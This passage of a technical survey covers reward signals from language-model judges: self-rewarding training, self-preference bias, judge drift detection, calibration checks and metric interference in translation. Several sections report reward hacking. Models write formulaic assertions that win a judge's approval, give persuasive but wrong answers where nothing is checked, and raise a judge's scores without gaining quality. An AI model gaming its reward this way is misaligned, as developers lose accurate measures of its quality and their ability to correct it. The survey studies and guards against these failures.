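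To separate these effects, Tan and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic with deliberately corrupted rewards. More reward errors slowed training and eventually made it collapse. For the same amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward correct ones. Tying the reward to the model's confidence strengthened good updates when the majority answer was right and bad updates when it was wrong.

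The proposed remedy, RLER, trains two copies of the model on different problems and pools their solutions. If the copies agree strongly, the reward is close to a majority vote. If they disagree, it is closer to the share of solutions with the same answer, so a plausible minority answer still gets some reward. RLER also trains on fewer of the majority's solutions when confidence is low. At the end, it merges the two copies into one model.

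The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DAPO problems and tested on six sets of competition problems with known answers:

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Model judges its own solutions | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Share of solutions with the same answer | 27.1% | 31.6% |
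| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Majority voting made the model more accurate on average but reduced the number of problems it could solve at all, as in the example with 100 problems. RLER avoided most of this loss, but it adds no outside information. Because the two copies start from the same model, a mistake they share can still win the vote.

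### Self-preference

A judge shows self-preference bias if it favours its own model's outputs more than human ratings support. A judge that picks its own model's answers 60% of the time may be right if people pick them just as often.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measured this excess using 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with human verdicts on five criteria. For each judge, they calculated how much more often it preferred a related model's answers than people did. They subtracted the same excess for six unrelated judges, since language models may share preferences that people do not. If people preferred a model's answers 50% of the time, a related judge 62% and the unrelated judges 55%, the self-preference would be 12 − 5 = 7 percentage points.

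Nine of the 12 combinations of judge and related model showed a self-preference of 5.2 to 11.0 points. It was strongest for overall quality and naturalness, averaging 5.7 and 5.3 points, and weakest for safety, at 1.7. But a model judged its own answers in only two combinations. GPT-4o mini favoured its own by 10.0 points, while Llama 3.3 disfavoured its own by 3.2. In the other ten, the judge rated a different model from its own family, and favoured that model in eight.

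The subtraction also weakens the link to human judgement. If all the judges rate the same pairs, the human figure cancels, so the result in the example is 62 − 55. A related judge that matched people exactly would then seem biased if the unrelated judges underrated the model.

Self-preference matters most when a judge compares different models. In self-rewarding training, every candidate answer comes from the same model, so an equal bonus for all of them doesn't change how they compare. The harm comes from a larger bonus for the model's most typical answers, which is close to what Tan's second measure captures.

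### Asking the model whether it is right

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (RLME) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. After each solution, the same model, with its current weights, received the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes".

Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as when the researchers rewarded correct answers. But in Tan's experiment, a model that judged its own solutions got worse. The studies used different models and scoring methods. GSM8K is also much easier than DAPO, and a model is more likely to recognize a wrong solution to a problem it can usually solve.

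When the researchers continued training well beyond this point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic. They repeated the final answer or asserted that it was the only logical conclusion, and the judge tended to answer "Yes" to such claims. Accuracy also peaked and then declined when two unrelated models, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, served as frozen judges, so the problem also occurs when a model is judged by a different one.

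The judge was still useful for catching faulty reasoning that checking the final answer missed. In another experiment, the training prompts included the correct answer. Models rewarded for matching it learned to justify whatever answer they were given, and at test time they often defended a random one. A model rewarded instead by its own judgment of whether the solution followed logically from the question reached over 80% accuracy on the same test.

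### How much outside information is enough?

Shafayat and colleagues used known answers only to decide when to stop training. They held back 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems, and accuracy on those problems peaked at nearly the same step as on the other tests. This method avoids the collapse but does not let training continue past the peak.

In RLME, the judge that supplied the reward saw the correct answers to a random share of the training problems, but the generator did not. With a share of 10%, accuracy stayed stable during extended training, and with 1% it declined only slightly.

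Surprisingly, 1% was enough. In Hardt's model of repeated retraining, an outside signal with a 1% share would take about 230 rounds to close 90% of the gap. The researchers suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's idea of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help. Suppose the judge gives a persuasive wrong solution a 99% chance of being correct and a plain correct one 95%. The persuasive solution then earns 0.04 more. If the judge sees the true answer, it might give the wrong solution 0.1% and the correct one 99%, so the correct solution earns 6.9 more. Over 100 problems, the persuasive solutions lead by a total of 4.1 on the 99 without the answer, which is less than the 6.9 they lose on the one with it.

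This also depends on the generator being unable to tell which problems come with an answer. If developers can check only mathematics, a generator could learn to be accurate in mathematics and merely persuasive elsewhere.

Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, relies on a different kind of transfer. According to its technical report, the model is first trained on preference data and then uses written criteria to compare its own answers to open-ended requests. It also answers questions that a program can check, and the results continually update the part of the system that acts as the judge. Moonshot aims for better judgement on checkable tasks to carry over to open-ended ones. The training is still only partly independent of the model's own judgement, because no outside source checks the verdicts on open-ended answers while it runs. The report does not separately measure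 how much the updates help, and it warns that the criteria may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous.

An accurate judge may still be of little use as a reward. In one *RLVP* experiment, the model caught every rule violation when judging its own work, but it also flagged about 6% of acceptable behaviour. Training with these judgements as the reward had no effect, while training with a program that checked the same rules worked in every run. A frozen copy of the judge failed in the same way, so the false alarms caused the failure, not changes in the judge. If only 2% of cases broke a rule, such a judge would raise about three false alarms for every real violation.

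Some evidence suggests that self-labelling can reduce the need for human labels on open-ended tasks. In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer on 15% of the human labels in a set of chat preferences. They then had it label the remaining pairs and retrained it on the labels it was most confident about. Over several rounds, its accuracy rose from 56.9% to 68.6%, close to the 70.5% reached with all the human labels. The first scorer was barely better than guessing, so some of the gain may reflect more training. The test also used existing answers rather than answers from a generator optimized against the scorer.

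RLME partly tests transfer. The researchers trained a model on reading-comprehension questions with known answers and added a reward for answers that the model itself judged to be supported by the text. On a separate test with passages that contradict common knowledge, accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 61.8% when they rewarded only the known answers. On the original kinds of question, accuracy fell from 62.1% to 57.0%. The model's own judgments therefore improved a quality that the labels did not measure directly, but every training question had a label, and the new test also had correct answers.

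Results are less encouraging for longer answers that a program cannot fully check. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used language models to grade medical and scientific answers against written criteria. With weak graders, the gains in their scores did not carry over to scores from a panel of stronger models from other families. Stronger graders reduced this exploitation, but the answers still became more complete while getting less factually accurate, less relevant and worse overall. The researchers had calibrated the panel against experts, but it also consisted of language models, so it may have missed errors that it shared with the graders.

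## Judge drift and the measurement of progress

Developers usually track a generator's progress by the average score a judge gives its outputs. That average can rise or fall because the generator changed or because the judge did. Researchers use "judge drift" for several different problems, and the remedy for one does not fix the others.

### Three meanings of judge drift

A fixed judge can come to agree less with people because the outputs it scores have changed. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use the term "judge drift" in this sense. Training a generator makes this likely. *Evaluating Automatic Metrics with Incremental Machine Translation Systems* (2024) looked for a similar effect by measuring the accuracy of fixed metrics on groups of translation systems, from the oldest to the newest. Accuracy most often declined. Each metric's accuracy fell clearly in at least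 seven language pairs, but held steady or rose in others.

The judge can also change, a problem that *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studies. Many judges are commercial models, and a provider may update one without notice. A colleague may edit the scoring prompt. Developers also change the judge on purpose when they refresh a reward model.

Finally, people's standards can change. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) describes how people revise their criteria as they see more outputs. A rater may start to mark down a habit, such as the "Okay" openings in the counselling study, only after seeing it many times. The judge then disagrees with the rater even though neither the judge nor the replies have changed.

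Developers can tell these causes apart if they keep a set of old outputs with their original scores and ratings:

| What changed | Judge's new scores for the old outputs | People's new ratings of the old outputs | Judge's error on current outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outputs | Same | Same | Larger than on the old outputs |
| The judge | Different | Same | May change |
| People's standards | Same | Different | May change |

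The raters should see old and current outputs mixed together, unlabeled. Some of the original raters should take part, because a new group may be stricter. Many judges give slightly different scores when they read the same output twice, so developers need to measure that variation before they call a difference drift. If two causes occur together, both sets of scores for the old outputs can change.

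### Average scores across a refresh

Suppose a scorer gives a generator's answers an average score of 1.2. The developers collect new preferences, refit the scorer and train the generator for another round. The new scorer gives the new answers an average of 1.9, although people like them no better than the old ones. This can happen because preference training doesn't fix the zero point of the scores, so the two scorers may have different ones.

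Rescoring the old answers with the new scorer exposes the problem. If they now average 1.9 as well, the apparent gain splits into

1.9 − 1.2 = (1.9 − 1.9) + (1.9 − 1.2)

The first bracket compares the new and old answers under the new scorer and gives the generator's contribution, which is zero. The second compares the two scorers on the old answers and gives the refit's contribution, which is the whole 0.7 rise. If the old answers had averaged 1.5 under the new scorer, the generator would have contributed 0.4 of the rise and the refit 0.3.

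The old and new answers should respond to the same prompts, because the free constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose the refit added 1.4 to every score for half the prompts and nothing for the rest. The new answers would still average 1.9. But if all the stored answers came from the first half, they would average 2.6 under the new scorer, and the generator would seem to have got worse by 0.7.

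Rescoring corrects for a shift in the scorer's scale but not for a change in the size of its units. If the next group of labellers is more consistent, choosing the better answer 88% of the time instead of 73%, the same difference in quality becomes a score gap of two points instead of one. Gains from two rounds are therefore comparable only if the same scorer computed both, which requires keeping answers from every earlier checkpoint and rescoring them all. Even then, a gain is only that scorer's prediction of what people would prefer.

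### Attributing a change to the system or the judge

When a product's average score falls, its developers have to decide whether to withdraw the latest version or distrust the judge. Li proposes storing a set of 200 outputs with human ratings, called anchors. After every five new outputs, the current judge rescores a random anchor. The product cannot affect the anchors, so only a change in the judge can shift the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings.

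A single gap is too noisy to show much, so the method accumulates evidence through a series of imaginary bets. A stake starts at 1, and each check multiplies it by

1 + λ · (b − g)

where g is the gap on this anchor, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, b is the average gap at the start, and λ is the size of the bet. This stake grows if the judge has become harsher, and a second one grows if it has become more lenient. If the judge has not changed, the stake stays level on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. A judge that scores five criteria needs ten such bets, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however often the developers look.

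For example, if the judge becomes harsher by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, g falls by 0.125. With λ = 2 and no noise, the stake grows by 25% at each check and passes 100 after 21 checks, or 105 new outputs. When Li simulated a shift of this size with noise, the median delay was 120 outputs.

A separate alarm monitors the product's own scores. If only that alarm goes off, the method attributes the fall in scores to the product. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of outputs after the product alarm, the method attributes the fall to the judge.

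Li tested the method on rated chat answers and on the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's early work, using human ratings as the anchor labels. Each simulated stream had 1,200 outputs, with a change after the first 300. Replacing the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised most scores by 0.02 to 0.07. The method detected this change in all 60 chat streams and 50 of the 60 summary streams, and never attributed it to the product. This is partly because the product alarm responds only to falling scores.

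A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered most scores, which could set off the product alarm. With a wide enough window, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 chat streams and all 120 summary streams. In half of these streams, the product had also got worse. The method reports only the judge's change in such cases, so developers have to recheck the product afterwards.

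The anchors work only if the judge rescores them often enough. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 outputs, the product alarm usually went off long before the anchor alarm, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 chat streams where only the judge had changed. Repeating an ordinary significance test after each new observation, a common alternative, raised a false alarm in 75% of the chat streams in which nothing changed.

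This method assumes that an unchanged judge is correct. If a generator learns to exploit such a judge, the anchor scores stay the same and the generator's scores rise, so neither reveals the problem. Detecting this kind of drift requires new labels on the generator's current outputs.

### Checking a calibration on a new generator

A judge's score can be useful without being on the same scale as human ratings. Developers can label a small sample of outputs, fit a curve that converts judge scores into expected labels, and apply it to the rest. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, test whether a curve fitted to one generator's outputs still works for another's. They label a sample from the new generator and compute the average of

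y − f(s)

where y is the label, s is the judge's score and f is the curve. If the average differs clearly from zero, they either fit a new curve or decline to report an absolute score.

They fitted the curve to answers from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, on nearly 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and the more expensive GPT-5 supplied the labels and the final measure of quality. The curve also held for the same model with a different random seed or system prompt, and for a larger Llama model. It failed for a version told to give confusing and unhelpful answers, overrating them by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test on programming problems, the check found a significant error of 0.065 when GPT-4o mini judged its own answers.

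Calibration raised the share of generator pairs ranked correctly from 91% with raw judge scores to 94% with the best calibrated method. It improved estimates of absolute quality much more. None of the 95% confidence intervals based on raw scores contained the true value, whereas about 95% of the corrected intervals did.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per generator. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 labels give the average a standard error of 0.02, which is small enough to detect an average error of 0.065. But a check on the average can miss errors concentrated in a few outputs. If 5% of answers exploit the judge and score 0.6 too high, the average error is only 0.03. If those answers make up half of the highest-scoring tenth, the average error there is 0.30. Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing each tenth of the scores separately when more precision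 is needed, and the top tenth is the natural place to start after reward training.

Their results do not show how well the check works on a generator trained against the judge, because none of the five generators was trained that way. A deliberately unhelpful generator is also easier to catch than one that has learned a subtle exploit. Because GPT-5 supplied the labels, a mistake that GPT-5 shares with the judge would be counted as correct.

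### Recalibrating after drift

Kleinkop and colleagues tested what happens when developers keep adjusting a judge instead of only checking it. Their judges were language models prompted to score e-commerce chatbot conversations for bias, toxicity and personalization. As human ratings arrived, an automatic procedure revised the judge's prompt by rewriting its instructions or scoring criteria or choosing new examples. Each stream had 500 conversation turns, and the mix of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214.

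The table shows two of the twelve configurations on streams that began with mostly low scores. It gives the average distance from the human rating on a five-point scale, with the improvement over an unrevised prompt in brackets:

| Judge and method | Before the change | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, rewritten criteria | 0.37 (58%) | 0.66 (−12%) | 0.52 (25%) |
| Gemma 4, chosen examples | 0.56 (40%) | 0.53 (40%) | 0.54 (32%) |

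The rewritten criteria did very well on the early conversations, then briefly did worse than the unrevised prompt. Kleinkop and colleagues think the revisions had become too specialized, but they did not establish the cause. By the end of the streams, all twelve configurations beat the unrevised prompt again, though most did not regain their earlier advantage.

Revising the prompt whenever the average error over the last 20 ratings reached 0.4 also helped, giving the rewritten criteria an overall error of 0.47, compared with 0.53 on a fixed schedule. The experiment assumed that a human rating arrived immediately after every turn, which few developers could afford. The drift also came from a change in the mix of conversations, not from a generator learning to raise the judge's scores.

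Recalibrating the judge creates a new version of it, as a refresh does, so scores from before and after are not comparable. Developers have to rescore the stored outputs each time.

### Why the reward cannot measure its own success

Suppose a judge approves 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. The starting generator gives good answers half the time, so the judge approves 55% of its answers. After training against this judge, the approval rate is 70%. If the judge's error rates have stayed the same, the share of good answers has risen to 80%. But the approval rate would also be 70% if the share of good answers were still 50% and the generator had learned to write bad answers that the judge approves 60% of the time.

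The judge's verdicts cannot distinguish these cases, and training against the judge makes the second more likely.

An old calibration curve does not show which case is true either. In this example, half the starting generator's answers were good. The share was 73% among answers the judge approved and 22% among those it rejected. Applying these rates to the new answers gives an estimate of 58% good, which is wrong in both cases. Landesberg and Narayan found the same weakness in their own method. When they changed the share of positive labels in the calibration data from about half to 30%, the estimates were 0.14 too low. A correction based on the judge's error rates avoided this bias, but it would give an estimate of 80% in both cases here. Labeling a sample of the new answers would show which case is true.

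A second scorer can help measure progress if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two scorers' errors are normally distributed with equal variance and a correlation of ρ. If training selects outputs that the first scorer overrates by 2 points on average, the second overrates them by 2ρ points on average. With ρ = 0.6, the second score rises by 1.2 points even if quality has not improved, and it would stay level only if ρ were 0.

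To estimate ρ, developers have to subtract a human rating from each score and compare the remaining errors. They cannot estimate it from how well the two sets of scores agree, since two good scorers agree mainly because they both track quality. Noise in the ratings makes the errors look more alike than they are, so several ratings per output are better than one.

### Metric interference in machine translation

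Translation researchers have the best evidence on how far a second scorer can be trusted. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term metric interference for evaluating a system with a metric that shaped its outputs, or with a related one. Most of the learned metrics they tested had been trained on similar data.

In one experiment, a translation model wrote 20 candidates for each sentence, and a metric picked the one closest to the others. The table gives average scores for English to Chinese, where higher is better:

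| Metric used for evaluation | No selection | Selected with COMET | Selected with BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 | 87.06 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 | 74.33 |
| CometKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 | 81.65 |
| XCOMET | 87.27 | 87.95 | 87.61 |
| chrF (overlap with the reference) | 43.23 | 39.75 | 38.91 |

Each metric's score was highest for the translations selected using that metric. CometKiwi and XCOMET scores also rose in both cases, which could be mistaken for independent confirmation. BLEURT and COMET gave conflicting results for this translation direction, but in the other three directions tested, selection improved the scores on all the learned metrics. As with BLEU, the fall in chrF does not prove that the translations got worse.

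The effect can change a ranking. At the WMT competition in 2024, a system that selected its translations with COMET came first in every language pair according to the automatic metrics, but not according to human raters. Pombal and colleagues measured how well different metrics reproduced the human verdicts in comparisons between this system and others. COMET scored 0.828, where 1 is perfect, and three other learned metrics scored between 0.820 and 0.822, so replacing COMET with one of them would not have helped.

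Their remedy, MintAdjust, learns to predict COMET's score from several other metrics, using translations that COMET did not select. It then replaces COMET's score for the affected system with the prediction. The substitution made no real difference across all pairs, but raised agreement from 0.678 to 0.685 among the strongest systems. They also tested metrics as filters for training data, where the distortion was milder, but did not test them as rewards.

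In the 2025 competition, three of the five automatic judges closely resembled parts of one entrant's reward. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, ranked most entries by combining XCOMET-XL, MetricX, CometKiwi and two language models that used a scoring prompt called GEMBA. They warned that learned metrics correlate strongly with one another and that some entrants had used GEMBA as a reward. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes the reward for the entrant Shy-hunyuan-MT, which combined XCOMET-XXL, a third language model with a prompt adapted from GEMBA, and a check on terminology.

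*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one. When professional annotators rated the translations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16 pairs. The automatic and human results disagreed most on Egyptian Arabic, where the automatic judges ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first but annotators gave it 3.2 out of 100, compared with 77.0 for GPT-4.1. Systems often produced Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, an error that metrics without information about the target language would probably not detect.

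Kocmi and colleagues say only that the reward may have contributed to the gap. The training was not a failure, since people ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT second for English to Chinese, and it was the best entry in the category for smaller open models in ten language pairs.

Researchers can limit interference by reporting different metrics from the ones they use for selection. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) used one version of CometKiwi only to choose translations, then evaluated the results with five other metrics, two of which measure overlap with a reference. It also used human ratings for English to Japanese. These ratings are the stronger check because XCOMET, one of the five metrics, rose in Pombal's experiment when COMET or BLEURT was used for selection.

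### A worked evaluation plan

Suppose developers update a chat assistant's scorer between training rounds and plan to check the assistant's progress at most ten times. They could combine four things.

The fixed anchor set contains 200 prompts, the starting generator's answers, and several human ratings of each answer. None of it is used in training. At each check, the current generator answers the same prompts, and the reward scorer and the judge rate both sets of answers. A change in the scores for the old answers shows that the scorer or judge has changed. People also re-rate 50 old answers from time to time to check whether their standards have changed. The anchor set cannot show how a scorer handles faults that the starting generator never had.

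Developers can measure progress with a separate judge that has a different base model and label source from the reward scorer, and that they never use to filter data or choose checkpoints. It needs little enough compute to run on thousands of outputs. It misses any error it shares with the reward scorer, and it becomes less independent each time developers base a decision on it.

At each check, people compare 400 of the generator's current answers to new prompts with those of the last accepted checkpoint, without knowing which is which. The win rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The raters also judge 100 of the highest-scoring answers, where exploits are most likely, and the developers report those ratings separately. A fault that occurs in one answer in 200 would still be absent from a random sample of 400 about 13% of the time. Raters also miss faults they cannot recognize,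 such as plausible false statements outside their expertise. The developers can add the comparisons to the scorer's training data, but only after the check.

The developers write down a stopping rule before training begins. They accept a checkpoint only if people prefer it to the last accepted one at least 56.5% of the time, and they stop training after two failures in a row. A checkpoint that was no better than the last accepted one would pass a single check about 0.5% of the time, so the chance of accepting any such checkpoint in ten checks is at most about 5%.

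The following figures are invented to show the rule at work. The reward column gives the current generator's lead over the starting generator on the anchor prompts, with both sets of answers scored by the newest scorer. The win rates are against the last accepted checkpoint:

| Check | Lead in reward | Unused judge's win rate | People's win rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 63% | 61% | Accept |
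| 2 | 1.1 | 60% | 57% | Accept |
| 3 | 1.7 | 58% | 51% | Keep checkpoint 2 and continue |
| 4 | 2.4 | 55% | 46% | Stop and return to checkpoint 2 |

The reward rises throughout, and the unused judge still rates the fourth checkpoint above the second after people have begun to prefer the second. Without the human comparisons, the developers would have continued training.

The rule rejects many small improvements. A checkpoint that people would prefer 55% of the time has only about a one-in-four chance of passing with 400 comparisons. Halving the standard error would take 1,600 comparisons per check. Developers who cannot collect that many could check less often. The generator would then have more time to improve measurably between checks, but also more time to pass its peak unnoticed.
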